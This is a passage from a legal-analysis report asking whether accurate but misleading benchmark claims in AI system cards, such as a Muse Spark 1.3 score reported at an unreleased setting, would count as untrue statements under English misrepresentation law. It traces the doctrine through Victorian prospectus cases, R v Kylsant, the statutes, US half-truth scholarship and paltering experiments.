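# True but misleading statements in AI system cards and benchmark reports, judged by the English rule on untrue statements

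## System cards, benchmark scores and the law of misrepresentation

A company that releases an AI model usually publishes a system card and a benchmark summary. The system card, which some developers call a model card, reports the model's tests, capabilities, risks and safeguards. The benchmark summary is a table or chart of the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Customers, investors and governments act on both. In English law, a person who induces someone to act by a false statement of fact may have to pay for the resulting loss. English courts can treat a statement as false if it gives a false impression, even when every word of it is accurate. This principle, which this report calls the untrue-statement rule, developed in cases about Victorian company prospectuses.

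The rule might catch a statement like the following. Muse Spark 1.3, a model that Meta released on 2 September 2026, scored 75.4 on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long programming tasks, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The figures come from Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, and there is no reason to think any of them wrong. But a programmer who read that sentence on launch day and paid for access would not have got the model that scored 75.4. The score was for the "max" setting, the model's highest level of reasoning effort, and according to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), Meta put off releasing max until it had finished additional safety testing. Buyers could use a lower setting, "xhigh", but the product page has no column for Muse Spark 1.3 at that setting.

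Is the sentence about 75.4 untrue, and if so, what would Meta have to add to correct it? The word "max" might be enough, or Meta might have to warn that nobody can buy max yet, or even give the xhigh score. Meta did include the word in the column heading and the warning in the launch post, so this example is not an accusation against the company. The problem is with the claim on its own, which is how most people see a benchmark score. No English court is known to have applied the untrue-statement rule to a system card or a benchmark table, so any answer has to rely on analogy.

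### What the documents contain and who reads them

Developers write system cards about their own products and largely choose which tests to report. The cards vary a great deal. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, about 476,000 words in all, and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some cards consist mainly of capability benchmarks, while others give much more room to safety evaluations, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. The number of quantitative tests ranges from a handful to dozens. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) model card is among the shorter ones, with a set of results and a link to a separate page for the methods.

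Few customers will read 30,000 words before choosing a model. Campsie and colleagues say the record has become hard to parse, and cite as a sign of this the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose analyses of single cards often run to book length. Researchers and policymakers do use the cards, though, and many more people use the scores. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from the Stanford University institute HAI, warns that decisions on regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of benchmark results. It objects mainly to companies that test a model on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make sweeping claims about "reasoning".

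### How a score depends on its settings

A benchmark score also depends on the number of attempts allowed, the tools, the computing budget, the version of the model and the tasks included. Even DeepSWE, a fairly careful benchmark, involves many such choices. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the benchmark's public results, the model works alone in a sealed container without internet access, and a hand-written program checks whether the software it produces behaves correctly. Each model attempts every task four times, and its score, called "pass@1", is the share of all those attempts that succeed.

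The leaderboard also includes a "pass@4" rate, usually defined as the share of tasks solved in at least one of four attempts. Suppose a model solves half the tasks every time and the other half exactly once in four tries. Its pass@1 is 62.5% (50% plus a quarter of the remaining 50%) and its pass@4 is 100%, and both figures accurately describe the same results.

All current entries on the DeepSWE leaderboard run through one harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and controls when it stops. A model tested at two levels of reasoning effort gets two separate entries. The leaderboard's maintainers therefore treat Muse Spark 1.3 at max and at xhigh as separate things to measure, which makes it harder to argue that the difference is a technicality.

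Other benchmarks show how much settings can change a score. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Meta lists Opus 5 at 68.3 with partial credit and at 31.4 when each task either passes or fails. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables from four launches in the same week and found that Anthropic and Google both gave Opus 5 75.4 on that benchmark. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%. Each comparison nominally involves the same model, so Marie is surely right that gaps this large reflect something besides capability: differences in the benchmark revision, harness, tools, budgets or scoring.

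Many comparison tables also combine scores from different sources. Marie reports that for DeepSWE, Meta ran its own model and took its competitors' scores from the public leaderboard. Marie sees nothing improper in reusing a public score if the developer identifies the source and the method is the same, but worries about comparisons in which the new model gets a fresh run at its best settings and its rivals get older or lower-effort results. For the first Muse Spark, however, Meta used the more favourable of a rival's self-reported score and its own attempt to reproduce it, according to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*. In the evaluation notes to *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google DeepMind disclosed that its own scores were pass@1, that it averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks, and that most of its rivals' scores were self-reported.

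An older case shows that disclosure can be accurate but incomplete. In 2024 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, using chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, pointed out that the other models in the comparison were tested without it, and that GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way. OpenAI's caption mentioned chain-of-thought but didn't make clear that the other models hadn't used it. *Evaluation Cards (2026)* proposes a template for reporting tests in which developers would answer such questions directly, including whether the results came from a version other than the released one.

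### How a result reaches a headline

Qualifications tend to be lost as a result is repeated. In the Muse Spark case, the fullest account was in a separate methodology document. The table on the product page kept the word "max" but omitted most of the rest. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then told interviewers that the model was "better than" GPT-5.6 Sol at software development, and the remark as reported did not specify a setting. The next day, Yang (2026) published *Meta 发布最强 AI 模型 Muse Spark 1.3，编码能力超 GPT-5.6 Sol* ("Meta releases its strongest AI model, Muse Spark 1.3; coding ability exceeds GPT-5.6 Sol"). The article did not mention that the max setting was unavailable.

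Other journalists did better. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) mentioned the delay near the end, and TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) made it a central point that developers could not yet deploy the version with the best scores. TechRepublic also reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had scored xhigh, the version developers could deploy, at 61 on its general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol at max. So the product on sale was perhaps not much worse than the headlines implied. But that index covers much more than coding, and a reader of Meta's table could not check this.

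### The elements of a claim

In his lecture *Careless Whispers and (Sweet) Little Lies*, Foxton (2025), a judge of England's Commercial Court, sets out the standard case of misrepresentation. One person makes a false statement to another, dishonestly or with some other legally relevant fault, and the other believes it, acts on it and suffers a loss as a result. A buyer who felt misled would have to prove each of these elements separately.

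First there must be a representation, which is a statement of fact made to another person by words or conduct. Pert notes in *Deceit, awareness and the Ivanishvili decision* that it can be express or implied. A score of 75.4 clearly qualifies. Mark Zuckerberg's description of the new model, "frontier performance almost too cheap to meter", is probably what lawyers call a mere puff, which doesn't qualify. Opinions fall in between. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the law, a statement of opinion implies that the speaker honestly holds it and, if the speaker is better placed than the listener to know the truth, that there is a reasonable basis for it. An AI developer is in about the best possible position to know the truth about its own unreleased model.

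The statement must also be the defendant's. A developer is not normally liable for a journalist's headline, but it might be liable for promotional material that it controlled. In *4VVV Ltd v Spence* (2024), Foxton J held defendants liable in deceit for untruthful marketing that a third party had put out, because they had controlled its contents.

Next, the statement must be false, which is difficult to decide in the benchmark example. English law imposes no general duty to disclose, so a seller may usually keep quiet even when the buyer is plainly making a mistake. This silence is a pure omission if it does not make anything the seller has said misleading. But a seller who does speak can be liable for a half-truth, an accurate statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Whether leaving out the word "max" is a pure omission or a half-truth depends on what a reader would take the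 score to mean.

The leading case on deceit, *Derry v Peek* (1889), has similar facts. In 1883 the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. It had that right only if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented. The Board later refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors. In the House of Lords, Lord Halsbury thought the statement untrue because likely investors would have understood it to mean that the company could already use steam. The directors' lawyers argued that the prospectus referred to the Act of Parliament containing the condition, so anyone could have looked it up. A developer that pointed to its methodology page in its defence would be making much the same argument.

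The analogy is limited because the prospectus claimed a right the company did not yet have, whereas Muse Spark 1.3 did score 75.4. In other prospectus cases, the courts extended the rule to accurate but misleading statements.

The claimant must also have relied on the statement, though it need not have been their only reason for acting. A customer who never saw the score, or saw it and didn't care, has no claim.

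### Fault, loss and who can sue

Peek lost on the question of fault. Lord Herschell held that deceit requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, careless whether it is true or false. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. The directors were not liable because they had honestly, though mistakenly, assumed that the Board would consent as a matter of course. On the same ground, a developer would not be liable in deceit if its staff sincerely thought readers would understand a score to be for max. Herschell warned, however, that the lack of any reasonable foundation for a belief may be evidence that nobody really held it, and that a person who deliberately avoids finding out the truth is as fraudulent as one who knows it. Motive makes no difference. The claimant doesn't need a contract with the defendant, so an investor or a rival's customer could in principle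 sue, provided the statement was aimed at people like them.

A customer who has a contract with the developer has an easier route. Section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 makes the developer liable for damages even without fraud, unless it proves that it believed the statement, and had reasonable ground to, up to the time of the contract. This reverses the burden of proof. A benchmark table stays online for months while new customers sign up daily, so the developer must reasonably believe it on each of those days. If the untrue-statement rule applied to the DeepSWE claim at all, the claim could mislead a customer who signed up in the first week of September but not one who signed up after max went on sale.

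People who have no contract and cannot prove dishonesty can claim only for negligent misstatement. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and broke it. Courts keep this duty narrow. In *Playboy Club London v Banca Nazionale del Lavoro* (2018), a bank carelessly vouched for a customer's credit, the recipient passed the reference to another company in its group, and that company lost money by relying on it. The Supreme Court held that the bank was not liable. As Foxton explains the decision, the speaker must ordinarily have known that the statement was likely to be passed on, and part of the statement's known purpose must have been for the eventual recipient to rely on it. A system card published to the whole world does not obviously meet this test for any particular reader.

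Criminal fraud is nearly always a matter for prosecutors. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits an offence by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. A representation is false under the Act if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. The prosecution need not prove that anyone believed the statement or lost anything by it, but it must prove dishonesty beyond reasonable doubt.

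Civil claims for damages require loss. Halsbury quoted the old maxim that "fraud without damage or damage without fraud" would not support an action for deceit. A programmer who spent a few dollars on Muse Spark 1.3 before switching to another model has very little to sue for, but a company that rebuilt its product around Muse Spark might have much more. Some customers may just want to get out of the contract, and English law allows rescission (undoing the contract and returning what each side received) even when the misrepresentation was wholly innocent.

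### Where English law applies

Most large AI developers, including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, although Google DeepMind is based in London. The English rule on untrue statements therefore does not apply to much of what they publish. English law does apply to some of their statements, for example where a customer's contract is under English law, or where someone in England acts on a published claim and suffers the loss there. If a contract chooses the law of an American state, that law will often also govern disputes about what the company said to sell the product.

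The English rule could still be a good standard for a regulator drafting disclosure rules, an outside auditor, or a developer deciding what its own launch charts must include. So it matters both whether an English court would call the bare claim about 75.4 untrue and whether anyone judging AI developers' reports, in England or elsewhere, should call it untrue too.

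## How English courts came to treat accurate statements as untrue

Lawyers who explain the untrue-statement rule tend to cite civil cases, one criminal case and several Acts of Parliament. In the civil cases, people who had bought shares wanted compensation or wanted to undo the purchase. The criminal case, *R v Kylsant* (1931), depended on the meaning of a few words in a Victorian statute about company directors. Parliament also made rules for prospectuses, at first about "untrue" statements and later about "misleading" ones. Anyone who applies the rule to a benchmark score should know which source they are relying on, because the sources do not all require the same things.

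### Overend, Gurney and Company

In 1865 the partners in Overend, Gurney and Company, a large London firm that lent money against commercial debts, turned it into a limited company and offered shares to the public. The promoters knew that the old firm had disastrous liabilities. The new company would in effect take these over under a deed that the prospectus did not mention. It collapsed within a year, in May 1866, and the shareholders had to pay what they still owed on their shares so that the liquidators could pay the creditors.

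In *Oakes v Turquand* (1867), a shareholder named Oakes wanted his name taken off the list of people who had to pay. The House of Lords considered the argument that nothing in the prospectus was inaccurate. Lord Chelmsford, the Lord Chancellor, agreed that it was all literally true, but objected that it concealed very important facts, and that this concealment "gives to the truth which is told the character of falsehood".

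Oakes still lost. The Lords held that a shareholder can cancel a purchase induced by fraud, but only until the company goes into liquidation, because after that the creditors are counting on the shareholders' money. Chelmsford's remark therefore did not decide the case, and it did not concern damages, for which the courts later required more.

William Peek (not the Sir Henry Peek who later sued the tramway directors) had bought his Overend Gurney shares on the stock market and had to pay almost £100,000. In *Peek v Gurney* (1873) he tried to recover the money from the directors. He lost too, because the prospectus invited people to apply to the company for new shares, and he had bought existing ones. In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns also said that mere non-disclosure, "however morally censurable", could not support a claim like Peek's, although it might justify cancelling a purchase. Such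 a claim required an active misstatement or, failing that, "such a partial and fragmentary statement of fact" that withholding the rest "makes that which is stated absolutely false".

Cairns's test is whether the statement is still true, as readers understood it, once the missing fact is added. Suppose a firm with two offices reports that Liverpool made £10,000 last year and leaves out that Manchester lost £50,000. The omission doesn't make the figure false if readers take it to be about Liverpool alone. But if the figure appears under the heading "How our business is doing", readers will probably take it to be about the whole firm, and then the missing loss does make it false. The main difficulty is therefore deciding what readers took the statement to mean, and Cairns gave no method for that. His phrase "absolutely false" suggests that he wanted a fairly stark contradiction.

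### A gold mine in Venezuela

The next case began as a dispute over £20 4s 2d. In 1890 the promoters of Aaron's Reefs Ltd issued a prospectus for a Venezuelan gold mine. They wrote that the property was "already proved to be rich" and needed only machinery to start making returns. They proposed to begin with a forty-stamp mill to crush the ore, and thought it "not unreasonable to anticipate" dividends of 100%.

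The report of *Aaron's Reefs Ltd v Twiss* in the Court of Appeal (Ireland) (1894) gives the history that investors were not told. Aaron's Reefs was the fourth company connected with the mine. The first two had gone into liquidation without paying a dividend, and the third had never worked the mine. In 1890 the third company sold part of the property for £25,000 to an intermediary, which resold it to Aaron's Reefs for £131,000. The first issue of shares would raise £50,000, of which £46,000 would go to the two sellers. The remaining £4,000 of working capital could not have bought the forty-stamp mill proposed in the prospectus, since such a mill cost between £20,000 and £30,000.

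Twiss applied for 100 shares after a friend read him the prospectus. The next year the company demanded another four shillings a share. He made inquiries in London, didn't like what he heard and refused to pay. The company forfeited his shares and sued him for the money, and he pleaded fraud.

The four Irish appeal judges split evenly, which left an earlier judgment for Twiss standing. Two of them found neither a fraudulent statement of fact nor a concealment of material facts. The other two thought the prospectus was fraudulent because the company's own contracts made the promises in it impossible to keep. The prospectus did identify those contracts by date and party, so a determined investor could perhaps have tracked them down, but neither of these two judges thought this was enough.

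The company appealed to the House of Lords, then the final court for Ireland as well as England, and lost in 1896. Its lawyers had argued that Twiss could not prove any specific allegation of fact false. Lord Halsbury rejected that test. In a passage quoted in i-law's legal textbook *Deceit The Lie of the Law*, he asked, "taking the whole thing together, was there false representation?" He did not care "by what trick or device or ambiguous language" the promoters had conveyed it. If someone intentionally gives a false impression through a number of statements, and induces another person to act on it, the impression is still false even if each statement is hard to fault by itself.

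This goes further than Cairns, who began with something the speaker had stated and asked whether the missing facts made it false. On Halsbury's approach, nobody has to identify a false sentence. But the passage is about people who *intentionally* give a false impression, so it describes fraud and isn't a general theory of truth. The facts also didn't really require such broad language. Twiss argued that nobody had ever proved the mine to be rich, and if he was right, the prospectus contained at least one ordinary false statement.

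### The Royal Mail prospectus

*R v Kylsant* is a purer example, because the figures were accurate. Lord Kylsant was chairman of the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, which headed one of the largest shipping groups in the world. The company had made large profits from the First World War and had set aside more money than it needed to pay the tax on them. When the shipping trade was poor in the 1920s, Kylsant used undisclosed reserves such as this surplus to help pay dividends, and the company's auditor, Harold Morland of Price Waterhouse, knew about it.

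On 29 June 1928 the company issued a prospectus inviting the public to lend it money at 5% interest by buying debenture stock. Museum Wales' catalogue entry for *Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, prospectus* describes a folded sheet with four printed sides, which an investor could easily have read in full. According to the extracts from the appeal judgment in Tax Management India's *1931 (11) TMI 6* (1931), the company opened the subscription list on 3 July and closed it by 4 July, after investors had applied for more stock than was on offer.

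Lenders want to know whether a company can pay the interest on its debt, which here would be £100,000 a year. The prospectus gave a reserve fund of £1,450,000 and an insurance fund of £1,311,755. It stated that the average annual balance available over the past ten years would have covered the new interest more than five times, so the average was more than £500,000. It also listed the dividends on the ordinary stock. *Directors and Public Issues* (1967), an article in the Melbourne University Law Review, summarises these as between 5% and 8% every year from 1911 to 1927, except 1914, when the company paid nothing, and 1926, when it paid 4%.

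The prospectus omitted the company's substantial losses from 1921 to 1927. The company had kept up its dividends only by drawing on reserves and on wartime profits that would not recur. Sir William McLintock, an accountant who investigated the group, calculated that Royal Mail and its subsidiaries together lost £804,663 in 1926 and £630,309 in 1927, according to a newspaper report of his evidence in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive. Some accounts date the outright losses only from the middle of the decade, but the last two years before the prospectus were certainly bad.

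A ten-year average can easily hide recent losses. A company that made £2 million a year for three years and then lost £100,000 a year for seven would have an average profit of £530,000. That figure would be correct, but a lender could learn almost nothing from it about whether the company could pay next year's interest. Royal Mail's dividends perhaps hid its losses even better, since most people assume that a company pays dividends out of current earnings. In July 1929, a year after the prospectus, The Spectator (1929) still reported that Royal Mail had maintained its dividends "all through the lean post-War period".

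### Two acquittals and a conviction

Kylsant's trial opened at the Old Bailey in July 1931. All three counts were under section 84 of the Larceny Act 1861, which made it a crime for a director to publish a written statement or account that he knew to be "false in any material particular", if he had one of several specified intentions. The first two counts concerned the annual accounts for 1926 and 1927, and Morland was tried with Kylsant on those. The Crown alleged that the accounts falsely showed a trading profit in years of loss, according to the Otago Witness' *The Kylsant Case* (1931). The third count, against Kylsant alone, concerned the prospectus.

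The jury acquitted both men on the accounts and convicted Kylsant on the prospectus. He was sentenced to twelve months in prison. The same hidden transfers lay behind both documents, and juries don't give reasons for their verdicts. The defence on the accounts was surely helped by Lord Plender, a very eminent accountant, who testified that firms of the highest repute used secret reserves in the same way. The appeal judges also mentioned that the published accounts contained information the outside public did not have. The words "adjustment of taxation reserves" in the accounts gave at least some indication of what had happened. The judges called this "a somewhat abstruse expression", but even such an obscure disclosure may have made a difference.

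Kylsant's lawyers had a respectable argument on appeal, because section 84 required a statement to be false in a "particular", nobody could find a false figure in the prospectus, and courts are supposed to read criminal statutes strictly. The trial judge, Mr Justice Wright, had accepted the need for a strict reading but told the jury that it must also be reasonable. He thought section 84 could apply even if the prosecution could not point to specific false words or figures, because otherwise it would exclude some of the most important kinds of false document. But where the alleged fraud lay in concealment, the prosecution had to show at the outset that the document was part of a deliberate scheme to deceive.

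Wright also explained why the trading record was material to someone buying debentures, even though it arguably hardly mattered to a buyer who had the company's assets as security. He said such a buyer wants a regular income from the company's earnings, not the trouble of seizing its assets. He thought it was common sense that the buyer would not lend to a company with years of unprofitable trading behind it.

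The Court of Criminal Appeal dismissed the appeal on 4 November 1931. The judgment quotes Lord Chelmsford from *Peek v Gurney*, Lord Halsbury from *Aaron's Reefs*, and Lord Macnaghten's remark in *Gluckstein v Barnes* (1900) that "sometimes half a truth is no better than a downright falsehood". According to the cabled report in Papers Past's *Ample Evidence*, Mr Justice Avory said that the prospectus was false in a material particular because it conveyed a false impression. The prospectus gave investors figures that appeared to disclose the company's existing position but concealed it. It implied that the company was sound and that a prudent person could safely invest, mainly through the statement about regular dividends, which was misleading because it omitted that the money came from abnormal wartime earnings. Kylsant knew how the company had paid the dividends, so the jury could find that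 he knew the prospectus was false.

The court even thought that Wright had been too favourable to him, because Wright had told the jury that they must find an intent to defraud. Avory said that for this count an intent to induce people to subscribe or advance money was sufficient. That is easy to show, because every prospectus is meant to induce people to subscribe. The other requirement, that directors must have *known* the document to be false, protected honest directors.

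The court in *Kylsant* decided only what "false in any material particular" meant in section 84. Textbooks on contract law often cite the case to show that a half-truth is a misrepresentation. They aren't wrong about the principle, because the court took its idea of falsity from the civil cases, but Kylsant's conviction did not settle when a customer or an investor can claim damages.

A few years later the courts extended the criminal rule. Cox (2007), in *Business on Trial*, describes how Garabed Bishirgian and John Howeson tried to corner the world market in white pepper. By September 1934 they had committed to buy 11,640 tons, when the world produced about 12,000 tons a year. That month they raised money through a prospectus for a metal-broking company, James and Shakspeare, which was taking over the business that held the pepper contracts. The prospectus did not mention the pepper. Prices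 fell, the company went bankrupt, and in 1936 both men went to prison for a year on the same charge as Kylsant.

Sir William Jowitt, who as Attorney-General had prosecuted Kylsant, now defended Howeson. He argued that Kylsant had presented reserves as profits, whereas the pepper prospectus had merely left something out. The trial judge and the appeal court rejected any distinction in principle. Cox is not convinced that the prospectus was seriously fraudulent, and thinks the prosecution was partly meant to show that the authorities would not tolerate market-rigging. That is a good reason not to rely heavily on the case. The case is also consistent with Cairns's test, because a description of a trading business that leaves out a ruinous bet on pepper gives a false picture of the business. But it comes closer to punishing a pure omission than anything in *Kylsant*.

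### "Untrue" and "misleading" in the statutes

From 1867, Parliament required companies to disclose certain contracts in their prospectuses and deemed any prospectus that left them out to be fraudulent. The judges hated this rule, and Lord Lindley found it painful "to treat an honest man as if he were fraudulent".

After the House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* that the tramway directors were not liable because they had been honest, Parliament passed the Directors Liability Act 1890. It let investors claim compensation for "any untrue statement" in a prospectus without proving fraud, unless the director had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the version of the Bill that the House of Commons discussed on 18 June 1890 also covered misleading statements. One MP, Hanbury, observed that it drew "a broad distinction"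 between an untrue statement and a misleading one. By 2 August, when The Spectator described the clause after amendment by a House of Lords committee, liability was for "any untrue statement", and that wording became law.

The MPs plainly thought that "untrue" and "misleading" meant different things, and "misleading" was dropped, which counts against the view that "untrue" obviously includes it. This history made little difference in practice, because English judges at that time refused to consult parliamentary debates when they interpreted an Act. The Companies (Consolidation) Act, 1908 kept the phrase "any untrue statement", and Australian legislation copied it. *Directors and Public Issues* argues that Halsbury's approach must apply to those words too, and that making an investor isolate one statement and prove it untrue would contradict the cases.

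Parliament removed the doubt in section 46 of the Companies Act 1948, which deemed a statement in a prospectus to be untrue if it was misleading in its "form and context". The word "deemed" suggests that the drafters were not entirely sure Halsbury had been right, because lawyers use it to treat something as so when it might not be otherwise. The section also treated a statement as part of the prospectus if it was in a report that the prospectus incorporated by reference, so directors couldn't escape liability by moving a misleading statement into such a report.

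As the later rows of this table show, more recent Acts make people liable for a statement that is "untrue or misleading", rather than deeming misleading statements untrue.

| Provision | What it covers | Wording | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larceny Act 1861, s 84 (criminal) | Directors' written statements and accounts | "false in any material particular" | Knowledge, plus a specified intent |
| Directors Liability Act 1890, s 3 | Prospectuses | "any untrue statement" | None needed, but reasonable belief is a defence |
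| Companies Act 1948, s 46 | Prospectuses | Untrue if "misleading in the form and context" | As in 1890 for civil claims |
| Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, s 90 | Prospectuses, until January 2026 | "untrue or misleading statement" | None needed, but reasonable belief is a defence |
| The same Act, s 90A and Schedule 10A | Other information that listed companies publish to the market | "untrue or misleading statement" | A senior manager knew or was reckless |
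| Fraud Act 2006, s 2 (criminal) | Any representation | "untrue or misleading" | Dishonesty, and knowledge that it is or might be untrue or misleading |
| 2024 Regulations, reg 30 | Prospectuses, since January 2026 | "untrue or misleading statement" | None needed, but reasonable belief is a defence |

The last row refers to the Public Offers and Admissions to Trading Regulations 2024. *Public offers and admissions to trading regime*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives 19 January 2026 as the date the new system took over. Regulation 30 has replaced section 90 for prospectuses, while section 90A still covers what listed companies tell the market at other times. Investors who sue under section 90A must also show that they relied on the information.

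The reasonable-belief defence in Schedule 2 to the 2024 Regulations requires a director to have made reasonable enquiries. Two other rules matter for selective reporting. If a prospectus has to state that something is absent and the company leaves this out, the law treats the prospectus as stating that there is no such thing. Silence counts as a statement here only because a rule required the company to address the point. And nobody is liable on the basis of a prospectus's summary alone, unless the summary is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent when read with the rest of the document, or lacks key information that the rules require. A similar rule for launch charts would let an AI developer point to the qualifications in its system card.

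Every provision in the table except the Fraud Act is about companies and their investors. A customer who buys access to a model has to rely on the general law of misrepresentation, and therefore on the judgments of Cairns and Halsbury. The Fraud Act does apply to selling software, but it doesn't define "misleading", and it deals with silence in a separate offence, section 3, which requires a legal duty to disclose.

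### The rule and its limits

The cases support a version of the rule under which a statement of fact is untrue if it would give its intended readers, taking the document as a whole, a false impression about something material. This holds even if every word and figure in the statement is accurate.

The rule applies only where someone has made a statement. The judges in *Peek v Gurney* agreed that silence alone is not enough for damages, and in *Kylsant* the Crown could point to the list of dividends as the main source of the false impression. Someone who complains about a missing fact has to say which published words or figures the omission makes false, and in what sense.

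The rule also determines only whether a statement is untrue. Halsbury was describing people who mislead intentionally, and Kylsant went to prison because he knew where the dividends came from. A company can innocently publish a statement that is untrue in this sense, and the legal consequences then depend on the kind of claim.

Reading the document as a whole can help either side. A clear qualification on the next page may correct a misleading figure. If Royal Mail had reported its losses beside its dividends, investors would have had little reason to complain. But a vague or incomplete reference may not be enough. The Aaron's Reefs prospectus was misleading even though it identified the contracts that made its promises impossible.

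The omitted facts in these cases were extreme: a bank was ruined, a mining company could not afford its mill, and a borrower had been losing money for years. Almost anyone who knew this would have kept their money. None of these judges had to decide whether an accurate figure becomes untrue because it is somewhat flattering, and Cairns's "absolutely false" and Halsbury's "false impression" could well lead to different answers.

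## The case for judging a report by the impression it leaves

The fullest recent defences of a broad half-truth rule come from the United States, where many judges apply a narrow one. They concern Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, which prohibits untrue statements and the omission of any material fact needed to make a company's statements "not misleading". Its wording is close to that of the English untrue-statement rule. The disagreement is about how judges should apply Rule 10b-5.

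### The right to stay silent

The US Supreme Court faced this problem in 1817, in *Laidlaw v Organ*. A merchant named Organ learned that the War of 1812 had ended, which was bound to raise the price of tobacco, and bought a large amount from Laidlaw without telling him. The Court held that Organ had no general duty to share the news. But Laidlaw had asked whether there was any news, and Organ had said nothing. The Court sent that part of the case back for a further hearing on whether Organ had "imposed" on him. *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (Langevoort, 2025) complains that the second half of the decision has been forgotten in American law.

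Langevoort, a law professor at Georgetown University, accepts that companies need some secrets. But a right to keep them also protects a company that is hiding bribes or a collapse in sales, and companies in trouble rarely stay silent. He imagines a chief executive whose largest customers have cut their orders because of poor quality. At an upcoming investor conference, she plans to talk only about an exciting new product and the company's careful cash management. Everything she says will be true. Under a weak half-truth rule, she can reassure investors with this good news and claim a right to stay silent about the cut orders. Langevoort therefore thinks that a right to silence needs "robust limits", and that the half-truth rule is the best of them.

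Langevoort argues that sensible listeners assume more than a speaker's words state because people have to trust each other to communicate at all. If a stranger asks for directions to a restaurant and a local gives them accurately, the stranger will assume that the restaurant is open, so a local who knows that it has closed should say so. Langevoort takes seriously the objection that listeners should rely only on the words, especially when the speaker has a motive to hide something. In hard bargaining there is less reason for trust, and a buyer can ask more questions. But where listeners have no practical way to ask whether a statement is complete, he would make the speaker responsible for completing it. Readers of system cards are usually in that position.

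His next example is a landowner who tells a buyer about two possible new roads near the property but not about a third, which might cut it in half. American judges agree that this is a half-truth. Langevoort thinks the same of a company that must report the significant trends affecting its business but describes two fully and leaves out the worst. The Supreme Court, however, treated a similar gap as a pure omission in *Macquarie v Moab* (2024). He concedes that a company which openly refused to report its trends would deceive nobody, even if it broke the reporting rules. This limits how far his argument applies to AI, because investors assume the list of trends is complete when a regulation requires it to be, and readers of a voluntary system card often have no such reason to assume that it is complete.

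Warnings can also be half-truths. In its annual report of February 2017, Facebook told investors that improper access to its users' data could harm its business. Investors later sued, alleging that the company already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused data. Two of three appeal judges let the claim proceed. The third objected that Facebook had not claimed in the warning to have been free of significant breaches. That is literally correct, but warning that something might happen usually gives the impression that it hasn't happened yet.

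### Half-truths as acts of communication

In *Doing Things With Half-Truths* (2025), the legal scholar Azmat traces the disagreement to a mistake about language. He calls the prevailing American approach "Half-Truth Textualism", in which judges separate what a company literally said from what it implied, and "pure" omissions from other kinds, as if a disclosure were just a string of words. Azmat wants judges to treat a disclosure as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, such as promising, warning or reassuring. To decide whether a reassurance misleads, a judge has to consider who gave it, to whom and for what purpose.

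Azmat argues that the old common law dealt with half-truths better than modern securities law does, because it treated them as one of the many forms of fraud and kept its definitions flexible. Lord Halsbury, for example, did not care "by what trick or device" the gold-mine promoters had misled people. An American appeals court took a textualist approach in *Newtyn Partners v Alliance Data* in January 2026. According to *Sixth Circuit Clarifies When ‘Half Truths’ Are Actionable* (2026), the court held that a statement cannot be a half-truth if it and the omitted fact are at different "levels of generality". But people often draw conclusions about particulars from general statements, as when a buyer hears that the owners have looked after a house well and so does not expect a hole in the bedroom ceiling.

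Azmat also predicts that textualism will encourage companies to play with words, particularly in narrative passages, where an omission can change the meaning most. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) provides some evidence for this from two experiments, one with members of the public and one in which academic researchers described findings to policymakers. An incentive to persuade made people 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers, and they slanted the words more than the numbers. If people who write system cards behave similarly, an auditor who checks only the figures will probably miss the more slanted part of the report.

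Azmat proposes that judges look for intentional concealment of material facts, which he expects would make weak claims harder to bring. The English rule, which does not make untruth depend on intention, works better for deciding what a system card should say, because an omission misinforms readers equally whether it was deliberate or accidental.

### Experiments on paltering

Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to mislead "paltering". *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on it, most of them about negotiation.

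In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start that year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half the participants could tell the truth or lie by saying it never had. The other half could tell the truth or palter, which means to mislead with true statements, by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Telling the truth gave a 30% chance of a $1 bonus, paltering 60% and lying 80%. Although paltering paid less than lying, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. On a seven-point scale, people rated the palter at 4.05 for ethics and the lie at 2.12.

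Another experiment measured the damage. Eighty students played the owners of land worth far more for commercial development than for housing. They negotiated face to face with buyers who were secretly working for the researchers and who all planned to develop the land commercially. When the students asked about this, some buyers admitted it, some lied, and some paltered by replying that they had only developed residential property before.

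| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Sellers' rating of the buyer's honesty after learning the truth (1–7) |
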